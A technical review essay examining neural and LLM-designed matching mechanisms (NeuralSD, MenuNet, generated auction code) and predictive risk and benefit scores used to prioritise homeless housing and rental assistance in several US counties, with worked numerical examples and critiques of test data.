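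One of the published settings may have weakened this signal. To separate ties, the program adds each person's position in the order to their score before sorting, which puts neighbouring scores at least 1 apart. At a temperature of 0.1, the neighbour's share of a turn then falls below 1 in 20,000, so the softened sort is almost as rigid as the ordinary one.

### What NeuralSD learned

Maruo and colleagues generated examples with three known rules. One was DA, and the other two maximised a total score based on both sides' rankings, either with equal weights or with double weight for a random third of the workers. They trained on 1,000 cases with up to 40 participants on each side, and tested on 750 cases with up to 200. The table gives the results for networks trained with 40 participants on each side and tested with 200.

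| Source of the examples | Measure | RSD | NeuralSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | Distance from the example matching | 0.585 | 0.580 |
| DA | Pairs who would both rather have each other | 9.36% | 8.96% |
| Equal weights | Distance from the example matching | 0.583 | 0.554 |
| Equal weights | Share of the best possible score | 89.5% | 91.5% |
| Double weight for some workers | Distance from the example matching | 0.584 | 0.559 |
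| Double weight for some workers | Share of the best possible score | 88.8% | 90.6% |

These improvements are all statistically significant but small. Two full matchings with no pair in common are 0.67 apart on this scale, so NeuralSD was still far from reproducing the examples. In markets with three on each side, the researchers tried every possible order to find those that came closest to the example. NeuralSD chose one of these orders about 46 per cent of the time, compared with about 42 per cent for a random order. Adding a penalty for instability to the training further reduced the share of pairs who would rather have each other, to 8.42 per cent at the largest size.

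Part of the gap may come from the serial dictatorship itself. In the DA example with three families, every family got its second choice. A serial dictatorship can't produce that result in any order, because the family that goes first gets its first choice.

The test data also limit what these results show about real use. Maruo and colleagues drew the attributes at random and made each participant prefer partners with similar attributes. The attributes fully determined the rankings, whereas a real family's income and address only partly predict which school it wants. The rule with double weights does not test whether NeuralSD can learn to favour a disadvantaged group. The researchers picked the favoured workers anew in each case, apparently without recording the choice in the attributes, so the network could not identify them.

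They also report that no participant was matched with an unacceptable partner, although in theory NeuralSD can produce such matches. In their data, two participants accept each other if their attributes are close enough, so acceptance is always mutual and such matches could not arise. They had no real dataset to test on.

The guarantee covers only rankings. Maruo and colleagues assume that nobody can falsify their attributes, which they consider reasonable because the attributes are public. But if a low income moves a family up the order, the family has a reason to understate its income, and the mechanism does nothing to discourage this.

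Like any fixed queue, NeuralSD also does not treat participants equally, because the same participant is always last for a given set of attributes. Maruo and colleagues acknowledge that favouring some participants can leave others dissatisfied, and they suggest adding fairness constraints.

### MenuNet: a menu computed from everyone else's rankings

Sun and Yokoo (2026), in *MenuNet*, let the network use people's rankings, but never a student's own ranking when it computes that student's menu. The network takes in the other students' preferences, the schools' priorities and the capacities, and gives each school a probability of being available to the student. The program then goes down the student's list. If a student ranks the schools c₁, c₂ and so on, the chance of getting the j-th is

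P(cⱼ) = p(cⱼ) × (1 − p(c₁)) × … × (1 − p(cⱼ₋₁)),

where p(c) is the probability that school c is available. In words, the school must be available and every school higher on the list must be unavailable. Any remaining probability is the chance of getting no place.

Suppose A is available with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.8, and a family values A at 10, B at 9 and anything else at 0. If it ranks A first, it gets A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, for an expected utility of 8.6. If it ranks B first, it gets B with probability 0.8 and A with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, for an expected utility of 8.2.

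The proof of strategy-proofness generalises this comparison. Take two schools, c and c′, next to each other on a list. Putting c ahead of c′ instead of behind it changes expected utility by

α × p(c) × p(c′) × (v(c) − v(c′)),

where v is the student's value for a school and α is the chance that no school higher on the list was available. In the example this is 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. If the student prefers c, the change cannot be negative. Any false ranking can be turned into the true one by swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and no such swap lowers expected utility. The menu stays the same throughout because the student's own report does not enter it. The argument works for any values that fit the ranking, so MenuNet is strategy-proof in the strong sense.

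### What MenuNet optimises

The mechanism's structure guarantees strategy-proofness, so the training objective can cover other goals. Sun and Yokoo's objective combines average expected utility with penalties for envy, waste and overfilled schools. They allow schools to exceed their capacities by a limited total, called the slack. Under this rule, a stable assignment may not exist, so they aim to spread the unavoidable envy and waste among students.

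The penalties for envy and waste both start from how much more a student values a school than their own expected result, counting zero if they value it less. For envy, the program multiplies this amount by the chance that another student with lower priority at the school gets a place there. For waste, it multiplies the amount by the room at the school, up to a maximum of 1. Room is the number of places the school does not expect to fill, plus any unused slack. The loss includes the size of these quantities, the worst case and the variation between students.

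Because the calculation uses expected results, it can miss envy that families would notice. Suppose a student values A at 10, B at 4 and C at 0, and has an equal chance of getting A or C. The expected value is 5, which is more than the value of B, so the calculation finds no envy of anyone at B. But half the time the student ends up at C and may see someone with lower priority at B.

The capacity penalty also uses expected numbers. The program adds up the students' chances at each school to get its expected intake, then adds the excesses over capacity across all schools. If this total overflow is Ω and the slack is k, the penalty is

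αΩ if Ω ≤ k, and αk + β(Ω − k)² + γ(Ω − k) if Ω > k,

where α, β and γ are positive weights chosen by the designer. The penalty therefore rises much faster once overflow exceeds the slack, but it does not rule out an excess.

### MenuNet against RSD and DA

Sun and Yokoo tested markets of 100 to 2,000 students and 10 schools. They drew the rankings from a Mallows model, which generates random variations on a shared ranking. The schools had places for 60 per cent of the students, and slack for up to another 5 per cent. With 1,000 students, the schools could admit at most 650, which left at least 350 without a place. Sun and Yokoo used 1,000 training cases and 100 test cases for each market size. Training on markets of 1,000 students took about ten minutes on a laptop processor, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of students.

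MenuNet produced less envy than RSD and less waste than DA, and spread both more evenly among students. Welfare was slightly lower than under either rule, which Sun and Yokoo attribute to the other goals in the loss function.

The comparison is less demanding than it sounds. RSD ignores priorities, so it is bound to create envy, while DA divides the slack among schools in advance and wastes whatever the less popular schools do not need. As with EMERGENT, a coin toss between the two rules is a better benchmark. It would on average produce half of RSD's envy and half of DA's waste, counted in the final assignments. It would also be strategy-proof, because each rule is, and its average welfare would lie between theirs, which puts it above MenuNet's. Sun and Yokoo did not test such a mixture. MenuNet may still have an advantage over it, because MenuNet spreads envy and waste more evenly.

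The RSD baseline may also have had a looser capacity limit than MenuNet. According to the paper's appendix, RSD keeps a school open as long as total enrolment across all schools stays below total capacity plus slack, so a popular school could fill far beyond its own capacity. MenuNet's penalty discourages such overfilling. If the experiments used this version of RSD, some of its welfare advantage comes from the looser limit.

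### Expected intake and actual seats

MenuNet's formula gives each student's chances separately, and the authority still has to turn them into an assignment. Suppose a school has 60 seats and 100 students each have a 0.6 chance of a place there. The expected intake is 60, but if the authority draws for each student independently, the school overfills 46 per cent of the time and has at least six students too many about 13 per cent of the time.

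Slack absorbs some of this variation, but none is left for chance if the network's expected intakes already exceed capacity by the full slack. Suppose there are 1,000 students, ten schools with 60 seats each and a slack of 50, and every student has a 6.5 per cent chance at every school. Expected intake is 65 students per school, which exceeds capacity by exactly 50 in total. With separate draws, the actual overflow averages about 62, because empty seats at one school do not cancel the excess at another.

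A coordinated lottery solves the problem without changing anyone's chances. If two students each have an even chance of one seat, the authority can toss one coin to decide which of them gets it, instead of a separate coin for each student. The general version is the lottery over whole assignments that Budish and colleagues described for PS. The mechanism stays strategy-proof in the standard model, which Mennle and Seuken use in *Partial Strategyproofness* (2014), because that model assumes a person's expected utility depends only on their own chances. A student's report can still affect who else gets in, and families with siblings or close friends in the same round may care about that.

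Such a lottery exists whenever each school's expected intake is within its capacity. It also exists under Sun and Yokoo's slack rule if expected overflow is within the slack, although they warn that it may not, because the limit on total overflow overlaps with the limits at individual schools. The extra seats can be treated as a shared pool, with places from the pool counted separately from each school's own places. The limits on schools' own places and on the pool then apply to sets that don't overlap with one another. The same is true of the sets for the limits of one place per student, so the condition of Budish and colleagues is met. *Online Appendices for Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms* (Budish, Che and colleagues, 2012) proves that under this condition the extreme points of the set of permitted tables are whole assignments, and every other permitted table is a mixture of them.

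A coordinated lottery cannot make a table feasible if its expected overflow exceeds the slack. Sun and Yokoo found small excesses in a few test cases. Other kinds of limits can make a lottery impossible too. Suppose a school may take at most one of students 1 and 2, at most one of 2 and 3, and at most one of 1 and 3. If each student has a 1/2 chance of a place, all three limits hold in expectation and the expected intake is 1.5, but no permitted assignment takes more than one student. Anyone who applies MenuNet to overlapping diversity quotas could face this problem.

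### Why a later repair can reward lying

An authority might instead draw separately and then remove students from overfilled schools. In the earlier example, the family has a 0.5 chance that A is available and a 0.8 chance that B is. Suppose A turns away one in five of the students drawn for it, leaving them without a place, while B has room for everyone. The honest ranking is now worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.6, while putting B first is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 8.0. The family therefore does better by lying, although its menu never depended on its report.

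Letting students choose in random order from whatever is left on their menus can also fail to be strategy-proof. Under MenuNet, a student's report affects other students' menus, so it can change what earlier students take and what is left when the student's turn comes. *Matching with Choice* (2025), which designs menus of healthcare providers for patients, avoids this by fixing all the menus before anyone responds. Patients then choose in random order among the providers still available, which respects capacity and gives them no reason to choose anything but their favourite.

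Narasimhan and Parkes use a repair, due to the economist Hashimoto, that preserves strategy-proofness. For each person, the program holds the others' reports fixed and checks every report the person could make. If any of them would lead to a clash, the person gets nothing. Because the check covers all possible reports, the one the person submits doesn't affect whether they pass. But the repair can leave people without places even when seats are free. Suppose two families can each choose between A and B, with one seat in each, and both want A. Both fail the check, and both seats stay empty. As the rule is written, a single clash between two families also leaves every other family without a place. Narasimhan and Parkes first train the mechanism to avoid clashes on sample data, so that the repair changes little. Even so, a school district could not accept even a small risk of this result.

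Auction designers can adjust prices instead, which school authorities cannot do because school places have no prices. *GemNet* (2024) trains a network to produce a menu of items and prices for each bidder, then changes the prices until no two bidders choose the same item. A bidder's own bid does not affect the changes to their menu, so the auction stays strategy-proof.

### Mechanisms written as code

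A language model can also write the rule itself as a short, readable program. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025), in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, leave one function blank, such as the one that decides who wins an auction, and ask a language model to fill it in. Fixed code written by the researchers corrects the result so that it has the required properties, and a simulation scores the corrected version. The framework then gives earlier functions back to the language model to build on, and repeats the process many times. Because the score includes any loss from the correction, the search favours functions that need little correcting.

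In a single-item auction, the correction ensures that a bidder who wins with one bid would also win with any higher bid. If the generated function breaks this rule, the correction raises the winner's price to the lowest level above which they always win. If the winner's bid is below that price, the item stays unsold.

Their other application shows how easily a correction can reward lying. Four people bid for two identical items, and because there is no seller to keep the payments, the mechanism returns as much of the money as it can. Each person's refund depends only on the other bids, but the refunds may add up to more than the winners paid. The simple correction deducts the excess equally from everyone, as far as their refunds allow. If refunds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 exceed the payments by 0.2, each person loses 0.05. But a person's own bid can affect the excess, and therefore the deduction.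 Liu and colleagues instead deduct the most that the person could have lost with any bid. Hashimoto's repair uses the same principle, but here people lose part of a refund rather than a school place.

In tests with two items and four bidders, where winners pay about 0.80 in total on average, the generated code returned an average of 0.584. The best earlier hand-written rule returned 0.494, and a neural network returned 0.625, about three quarters of the money. The generated code reached 0.592 when the language model could imitate the network's outputs. In an auction with two bidders whose values were related, the generated code earned 0.3857, the same as an established hand-designed rule, and a network earned 0.3878.

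Liu and colleagues also checked whether the search could rediscover a well-known formula for the best single-item auction. GPT-3.5 Turbo found it after about 200 rounds. Stronger models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 produced it within one or two rounds and cited the original theory, so they were probably recalling it. The researchers note that recall is little help with an unsolved problem. All these models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may do better.

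As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a matching mechanism generated this way. The closest work that year is in other fields. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) uses a language model to search for readable hospital policies and tests them in simulations where healthcare providers respond in their own interest. *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) applies AI-guided search to a known rule for trade between a buyer and a seller.

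A school assignment rule generated by a language model would need a correction that does not leave children without places. No correction would be needed if the model wrote only a function that sets priorities from fixed attributes and left the assignment to DA, which would stay strategy-proof for families.

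## Predicted scores that decide who is housed first

Much like NeuralSD, homelessness agencies in the United States already compute an order from people's attributes and offer homes in that order. Applicants' preferences affect the outcome mainly when they accept or decline an offer.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development requires local homelessness systems that it funds to assess people with a standard tool and prioritise the most vulnerable. For years the most common tool was the VI-SPDAT, an interview that turns answers about health, drug use and risky behaviour into points. Researchers criticised it as inaccurate and racially biased, and in December 2020 its publisher, OrgCode, told communities to phase it out. Some communities have replaced it with tools whose points or scores come from a model trained on past cases.

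### From county records to a waitlist

*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) studied one such replacement in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's VI-SPDAT interview took 45 minutes, and a county analysis in 2018 found that its scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. In August 2020 the county switched to the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), which needs no interview.

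AHA uses records the county already holds, such as those on jail stays, court cases, child welfare, health care and earlier use of shelters. Three models each estimate the chance of one event in the next 12 months: a stay in jail, a hospital stay for a mental health or addiction problem, or four or more emergency-room visits. The two health models count only care paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Each model gives a score from 1 to 20. The program groups the three scores into bands, adds them up and converts the total to a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 marks the tenth of people at highest risk. The inputs include age, gender and neighbourhood data, but not race.

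A caseworker then checks which programmes the person qualifies for, based on factors such as disability, military service and how long they have been homeless, and the county adds them to the matching waitlists. When a housing provider has a vacancy, it asks the county for a referral. The county removes anyone it cannot reach for 45 days from the list, unless they are in a shelter or in contact with a street outreach team. People who enrol with a provider get only a caseworker and help finding a home, and some never move in.

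None of the three predicted events is homelessness, and none of the models estimates what a home would change.

### Greatest risk and greatest benefit

Suppose an agency has two identical homes and four applicants, and somehow knows each applicant's chance of being homeless a year from now.

| Applicant | Chance without a home | Chance with a home | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
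| 2 | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| 3 | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| 4 | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

A risk score ranks the four applicants 1, 2, 3, 4, while a benefit score ranks them 2, 3, 4, 1. If none of them gets a home, the expected number homeless after a year is 2.3. Housing the two at greatest risk (1 and 2) lowers this to 1.8, and housing the two who would gain most (2 and 3) lowers it to 1.6.

The benefit order moves Applicant 1 from first place to last, which many people would find hard to accept. Applicant 1 may gain little only because these homes come without support. If a home with an on-site nurse would cut their chance to 40 per cent, the agency has the wrong kind of home for Applicant 1, and a benefit score for each type of home would show that. The order also depends on what the agency counts as a benefit, since a year indoors may keep Applicant 1 alive even if it ends in a return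 to the street.

Risk is easier to estimate than benefit, because an agency can compare its predictions with what later happened to people who got no home. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a home over the same period, so every estimate of benefit rests on comparisons between different people.

CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), the report of a three-year Los Angeles research project, stresses that a risk score is not an allocation rule. It cites a mathematical result that ranking people by vulnerability alone will not in general give racial groups equal outcomes, even if the score is perfectly accurate and unbiased, because the score leaves out how much each person benefits from what they receive.

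### Rules built on predicted benefit

*Designing Fair, Efficient, and Interpretable Policies for Prioritizing Homeless Youth* (Azizi, Vayanos and colleagues, 2018) proposes a points system that a caseworker could read. Each waiting young person gets points based on their features, such as age or a history of substance use, and on the type of home available. The home goes to whoever has the most points. An optimisation program sets the points to maximise the predicted rate of safe and stable exits from the housing programme, within limits the authority sets on how complicated the formula may be and how fair the results must be. On data from the US youth system, the resulting rules were fairer than existing practice and about as effective or more so.

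Two of the same researchers later worked on a design that uses queues instead of points. *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data* (Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues, 2022) starts from the youth version of the VI-SPDAT, which scores young people from 0 to 17. Under the usual recommendation, those who score 8 or more wait for permanent supportive housing, a long-term home with services. Those who score 4 to 7 wait for rapid rehousing, a short-term rent subsidy, and the rest get only basic services. Nobody had derived these cut-offs from evidence about which young people benefit from which kind of help.

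Rahmattalabi and colleagues used 2015–2017 records from 16 communities. After they removed 4,713 young people whose outcomes were pending or unknown, about 6,100 remained. A causal tree splits the score range into bands wherever the estimated effect of a home changes most, and each band becomes a queue. An optimisation program then selects which types of help each queue can receive. Within those limits, each home goes to the eligible person who has waited longest. The program also keeps the queues linked through shared types of help, so no group depends on a separate supply that might run short. This keeps the average wait as low as in a single queue.

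The researchers combined two models to estimate what would have happened under a different rule. One predicts each person's outcome under each type of help, and the other predicts which help the person was likely to get. The method works if either model is right. Suppose the outcome model gives each of 100 similar young people a 60 per cent chance of a stable exit with supportive housing. Each had a 25 per cent chance of getting it, and of the 25 who did, 20 had a stable exit, five more than predicted. Dividing five by 0.25 gives 20 more stable exits across the whole group, which raises the estimate from 60 to 80 per cent.

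| Rule | Estimated stable exits | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised queues | 75% | 143 days |
| Optimised queues, with a fairness rule for race | 76% | 143 days |
| First come, first served | 66% | 143 days |
| Recommended cut-offs, strictly applied | 63% | 182 days |
| What the communities actually did | 73% | 157 days |

Rahmattalabi and colleagues report, without stating the baseline, that the exit rate rose by 7 per cent for Black youth and by 15 per cent for those under 17, with waits as short as under first come, first served. The figure for age fits a comparison with actual practice, where the worse-off age group's exit rate was 64 per cent, compared with 74 per cent under the optimised queues with a fairness rule for age. The overall exit rate was only two or three percentage points higher under the optimised queues than under actual practice, a small margin for a result that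 comes from models rather than a field trial. Part of the measured effect of a home is also that the young person is living in it, because staying housed in a supportive housing or rapid rehousing placement counts as a stable exit.

The fairness rule for race uses race directly, making Black youth with middling scores eligible for supportive housing but not other youth with the same scores. When the researchers required equal eligibility at equal scores, the exit rate of the worst-off racial group fell from 76 to 73 per cent, still above the 69 per cent seen in practice.

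In these data, the estimated benefit of both types of housing rose with the vulnerability score, so ranking people by risk would give similar results to ranking them by benefit. The recommended cut-offs did badly because they assigned rapid rehousing to people who scored 4 to 7, although it helped those who scored above 7 most.

The difference between a household's risk and how much a service would help it was clearer in St. Louis. In *Community- and Data-Driven Homelessness Prevention and Service Delivery*, Kube, Das and Fowler used records of 10,043 households there to predict whether each would seek help again within two years under each of four services. About half the households still had homes, and for all of these the best service was homelessness prevention, a one-off payment. The other half could get emergency shelter, rapid rehousing, or transitional housing, which offers up to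 two years of shared accommodation with social services. Households with at least two of three problems (alcohol, drugs and disability) were 6.1 percentage points less likely to seek help again after transitional housing than after rapid rehousing. Rapid rehousing was better for families with children and without those problems, by 3.2 points.

Kube and colleagues consulted local agencies and turned these averages into one page of rules. Households with several problems get priority for transitional housing, families without several problems get priority for rapid rehousing, and everyone else enters a lottery. In simulations, the rules cut returns by one percentage point, or about 50 of 5,101 households, for somewhat less money than the city had spent. Matching each household to its own best service cut returns by 2.2 points, or 113 households, but cost over $1 million more. Black households,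 about four in five of the total, gained no particular advantage under any of the schemes. Households headed by women did worse than those headed by men under every scheme, though the gap was smaller under the new rules.

The gains are small partly because the two main services have similar effects. On average, transitional housing lowered returns by 2 points compared with rapid rehousing, but the plausible range ran from a 12-point reduction to a 7-point increase. The researchers also defined "several problems" after seeing that households with mental health problems did relatively badly in transitional housing, so the rules need to be tested on new households.

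CESTTRR ran a similar simulation for single adults in Los Angeles. Recommending a type of housing by predicted benefit raised the share of people who did not return to homelessness within two years by at least 1.9 percentage points. Adding a requirement that favoured racial minorities barely lowered that share.

### Rental assistance before an eviction

Allegheny County also pays overdue rent for some tenants who face eviction, broadly in the order they apply. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that would let the county contact tenants before they apply. Every month, the model ranks everyone with a recent eviction case, using about 7,000 features from court, health and social service records. It picks the 100 people it predicts are most likely to use homelessness services in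 the next year, because the county can help about 100 people a month.

On average, 20 of the 100 went on to use those services, compared with 2 in a random selection and 3 among the tenants who had waited longest since a court cleared the way for their eviction. A much simpler rule, which picks the people who were homeless most recently, found 15. In each monthly group, about 50 people became homeless without ever asking for help. The model found 28 per cent of them and the simple rule 23 per cent, a difference of two or three people a month. A county would have to decide whether that difference justifies linking so many sensitive records.

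The model is very poor at identifying people who will become homeless for the first time, who make up about half of all those who become homeless. It found only 4 per cent of them, compared with 55 per cent of those who had been homeless before. Yet in the one monthly group whose histories Vajiac and colleagues examined, more than 80 per cent of the people who got rental assistance had never been homeless. Giving out the money by score would therefore take most of it away from tenants with no history of homelessness, the main recipients now.

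That would be an improvement if the money helped the new recipients at least as much. In a Chicago study that Vajiac and colleagues cite, people who called while funds were available were 76 per cent less likely to become homeless within six months than people who called when the funds had run out. But those callers had all asked for help, whereas the model selects people with long histories of shelter use and mental health crises, who may have more serious problems than a month's arrears. Vajiac and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may differ between the two groups, and they planned a randomised trial to test this.

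From September 2022, the model ran alongside the existing process without affecting decisions. Of the 100 people on the model's list, 22 used homelessness services within a year. The county had given rental assistance to only 12 of the 100, and 17 of the 22 had neither asked for help nor received it.

Vajiac and colleagues favoured models that identified a larger share of the Black tenants who became homeless than of the white tenants who did, because Black people made up 60 per cent of those who became homeless but only 14 per cent of the county's population. In the two best models, the share identified was 1.34 and 1.14 times as high for Black tenants as for white tenants. Both models identified a somewhat smaller share of women than of men, with ratios of 0.90 and 0.87.

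### What changed when Allegheny switched to AHA

Cheng and colleagues compared 6,542 assessments of single Black and white adults from before and after the county introduced AHA, up to March 2022. They counted a person as served if a housing programme enrolled them.

| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score, before | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Served, before | 14.5% | 17.6% |
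| Average AHA score, after | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Served, after | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Also assessed by questionnaire, after | 11.8% | 24.5% |

Under the VI-SPDAT, Black and white clients with the same score were equally likely to receive a service, but white clients tended to score higher. AHA removed that difference in scores, and the county followed the new scores, with each extra point raising the odds of a service by about a third. Before the switch, clients' AHA scores, calculated in hindsight, were unrelated to those odds. The gap in service rates between Black and white clients still did not shrink.

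Much of the remaining gap between white and Black clients came from a back-up questionnaire. The model uses county records, which contain little about people who have just moved to the area, so caseworkers also assess them with Alt-AHA, a short set of questions from the VI-SPDAT. The higher of the two scores counts. White clients were twice as likely as Black clients to go through Alt-AHA, mainly because the county had poorer data on white clients. Among people whose Alt-AHA score counted, 30.0 per cent of white and 15.4 per cent of Black clients got a service. Among those whose AHA score counted, the published totals imply rates of about 21 per cent for white and 20 per cent for Black clients.

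Taking the higher score can widen a gap even if both tools are fair. Cheng and colleagues found no correlation between the two scores. If both were spread evenly from 1 to 10 and unrelated, one score would average 5.5 and the higher of two 7.15, so a second assessment would add an average of 1.65 points by chance alone. But people with thin records may get AHA scores that are too low, and for them the questionnaire corrects a real error.

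This finding is based on only 399 Alt-AHA assessments. After the researchers adjusted for eligibility factors such as chronic homelessness, the racial gap within Alt-AHA was no longer statistically significant, although its estimated size hardly changed. The switch also coincided with the pandemic, when the county was moving people out of homelessness faster. The four researchers disclose that one of them had led the development of AHA.

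### The Los Angeles replacement for the VI-SPDAT

Los Angeles kept the VI-SPDAT interview but used data to reset the points given for each answer. CESTTRR's researchers linked 71,747 assessments of single adults to two years of county records and predicted whether each person would suffer at least one "adverse event". They chose the events with a community board that included people who had been homeless: emergency or inpatient hospital care, a mental health crisis, a jail booking or probation, a diagnosis of substance use disorder, or death.

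They measured accuracy as how often a person who had such an event scored higher than a person who did not. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and the VI-SPDAT was right 54 per cent of the time. New weights on the same answers raised accuracy to 64 per cent, or 60 per cent after adjustments to treat racial groups more equally. A model with access to full county records reached 83 per cent, so Los Angeles gives up much accuracy by using a form that a caseworker can add up by hand.

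The adjustments reduced bias. Among people who went on to have an adverse event, Black people were more likely than white people to have received a low score under the VI-SPDAT, by 5.9 percentage points on the project's measure. The new weights cut this gap to 0.7 points and the gap for Latino people from 3.2 points to 0.2.

The algorithm needed only nine questions, but the community partners restored others they considered important, bringing the total to 19. Most answers add one point, but being detained for more than 24 hours in the past six months adds five. This weighting makes sense for a score that predicts jail bookings, among other outcomes, but two people in equal danger on the street can score differently because the police detained only one of them.

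These accuracy figures come from answers to the old questions. The project then reworded most of the questions to encourage honest answers and tried the new form with 18 case managers and 49 clients. They liked it, but the trial was too small to show that it predicts better. CESTTRR expects the new wording to raise scores.

CESTTRR recommends giving people who score 17 or more a priority flag for supportive housing, without barring those who score lower. In the historical data, about 5 per cent reached 17, while over 60 per cent had reached the old threshold of 8. About 8 per cent of those assessed got supportive housing within a year, so the old flag covered far more people than there were homes, and the new one would cover too few to fill them.

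The tool is now in use as the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool. LA County HSH's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026) advertises sessions in April 2026 and describes it as the 19-item replacement for the VI-SPDAT for adults. In December 2025, a city council committee asked officials whether the existing score threshold was leaving supportive homes empty and how the new tool would differ, according to the Los Angeles City Council's *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report* (2025). LAHSA, the agency that coordinates the region's homelessness system, reports that the federal housing department announced on June 11, 2026 that it would suspend all funding to that system. Bitfocus' *Forms & Manuals* shows that another local homelessness system still lists the VI-SPDAT among its forms, in versions updated in June 2025.

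### Models trained on past allocations

Every model in this field learns from the records of people whom an agency has already sorted. If the agency's help worked, these records understate the risk that the people it helped would have faced without it. For example, people like Applicant 2 have a 70 per cent chance of becoming homeless if the agency does not house them and a 30 per cent chance if it does. If the agency housed nine in ten of a large group of them, only 34 per cent of the group would become homeless. Among people like Applicant 3, whom the agency never housed, the rate would be the full 50 per cent. A model trained on these records would rank Applicant 3 above Applicant 2, and an agency that followed it would stop housing the people it had helped most. The problem grows if the agency later retrains the model on cases that the model has sorted.

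CESTTRR's researchers adjusted their data statistically to remove the effect of past housing. Vajiac and colleagues made no such adjustment, and they note that their data cannot show what would have happened without assistance. Past assistance probably distorted their silent test only slightly, because so few people on the list had received it.

Estimates of benefit can also be wrong when caseworkers choose whom to house using information that isn't in the records. Suppose that half of a group have a relative who helps them and a 20 per cent chance of homelessness, while the other half have no such relative and a 60 per cent chance. Suppose also that a home would change neither figure. If caseworkers house everyone with a helpful relative and no one else, because they expect those people to cope, and the records don't mention relatives, the homes will appear to cut homelessness by 40 points.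 Rahmattalabi and colleagues had 54 recorded features to adjust for such differences, but they concede that unrecorded features may have influenced who got what. Some kinds of young people had never received certain types of help, so the data couldn't show how that help would affect them, and the researchers left the existing policy in place for them. The St. Louis data are better in this respect, because agencies there mostly served households in order of arrival and had no vulnerability score to sort them by.

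The records also measure contact with public services rather than need. Someone who sleeps in a car or on a friend's sofa and never enters a shelter counts as housed in the rental assistance data. Vajiac and colleagues argue that this matters less in Allegheny County, where winters are cold and a count found 83 per cent of homeless people in shelters, than it would in Los Angeles. AHA's data also leave out hospital stays that Medicaid did not pay for.

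### What caseworkers add

Caseworkers influence a score before anyone computes it. People say more about drug use or violence to an interviewer they trust, and under the VI-SPDAT a fuller answer usually meant more points. In a 2020 survey of 45 Los Angeles service providers, CESTTRR found that 52 per cent considered gaining clients' trust a serious obstacle. Only 13 per cent thought the questionnaire worked very well for white clients, and 6 per cent for Black clients. AHA avoids this dependence on the interviewer for most people, but caseworkers sometimes use Alt-AHA when the rules do not require it. Because the higher score counts, this can raise a client's score but never lower it.

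Cheng and colleagues describe Allegheny's eligibility rules as strict and the scope for changing someone's place in the queue after scoring as narrow, compared with bail or child protection decisions. Whether a person is housed still depends heavily on whether a caseworker can find them when a home becomes free.

Whether this discretion helps or harms varies by place. In Allegheny, the racial gap was larger on the questionnaire route, where caseworkers had more say. In Los Angeles, 51 per cent of those who got supportive housing between 2016 and 2018 were Black, a higher share than any score threshold CESTTRR examined would have produced, and 14 per cent of residents had no VI-SPDAT score.

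The youth study gives the most favourable evidence. It estimates stable exits at 63 per cent if communities had strictly followed the recommended cut-offs, and at 73 per cent under their actual decisions. Caseworkers may have known things about young people that the score missed. If so, that unrecorded knowledge also biases the estimates for every other rule compared, including the optimised one. Allegheny requires caseworkers to record why they used the questionnaire, so at least some of what they know is documented.

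## Random test rankings and real applications

The housing scores in the previous section come from records of real people. Learned mechanisms have had no comparable test, because their designers generated the rankings by computer. The simplest method uses uniform preferences, where every ranking is equally likely and each person's ranking is independent of the others.

### What uniform preferences leave out

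Under uniform preferences, schools differ in popularity only by chance. If New York's 68,000 applicants ranked its 700 programmes this way, and each programme had an equal share of 68,000 seats, about 96 per cent of applicants could have their first choice. This is because each programme would be the first choice of roughly as many applicants as it could take. In reality, 58 per cent of applicants got an offer from their first choice.

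Where families live also affects how they rank schools, since neighbours tend to have the same schools within reach. Most families rank only a few schools and know little about the rest, while uniform test data usually contain complete rankings.

In small test markets with one seat per school, people compete for the same seat only by chance. With seven people and seven schools, an average of 4.6 schools are somebody's first choice, so about two people in three could get their favourite. Five or more people share a favourite only 0.7 per cent of the time, which would be about seven of the 1,000 test cases that Tasnim and colleagues used for EMERGENT at that size. The chance that everyone has the same ranking falls from 1 in 36 with three people to about 6 in 10²³ with seven.

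An average over random test rankings reveals very little about contested cases. When three families have the same ranking, a family can gain a lot under RM by listing its second choice first. With seven people, a mechanism could fail badly whenever all the rankings were identical, and no digit of the published average would change.

EMERGENT's three-person test also cannot distinguish a model that has learned a general rule from one that has memorised the answers. Three people can submit only 216 different sets of rankings, even counting separately those that differ only in the names of the places. Each set came up about 19 times on average in the 4,000 training cases, so the 400 test cases almost certainly contained nothing new. With five or seven people, nearly all the test cases are new, but few are heavily contested.

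### Adding agreement with a Mallows model

Sun and Yokoo tested MenuNet on rankings from a Mallows model, which lets the researcher choose how much people agree. The model starts from a reference ranking that represents the common view. The chance of any other ranking depends on d, the number of pairs of places that it puts in the opposite order:

P(ranking) = φᵈ / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter φ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the model gives uniform preferences, and close to 0 nearly everyone has the reference ranking. With three places and the reference ranking A, B, C, Z is 1 + 2φ + 2φ² + φ³, which is 2.625 when φ is 0.5.

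| Ranking | Reversed pairs | φ = 1 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 16.7% | 38.1% | 67.2% |
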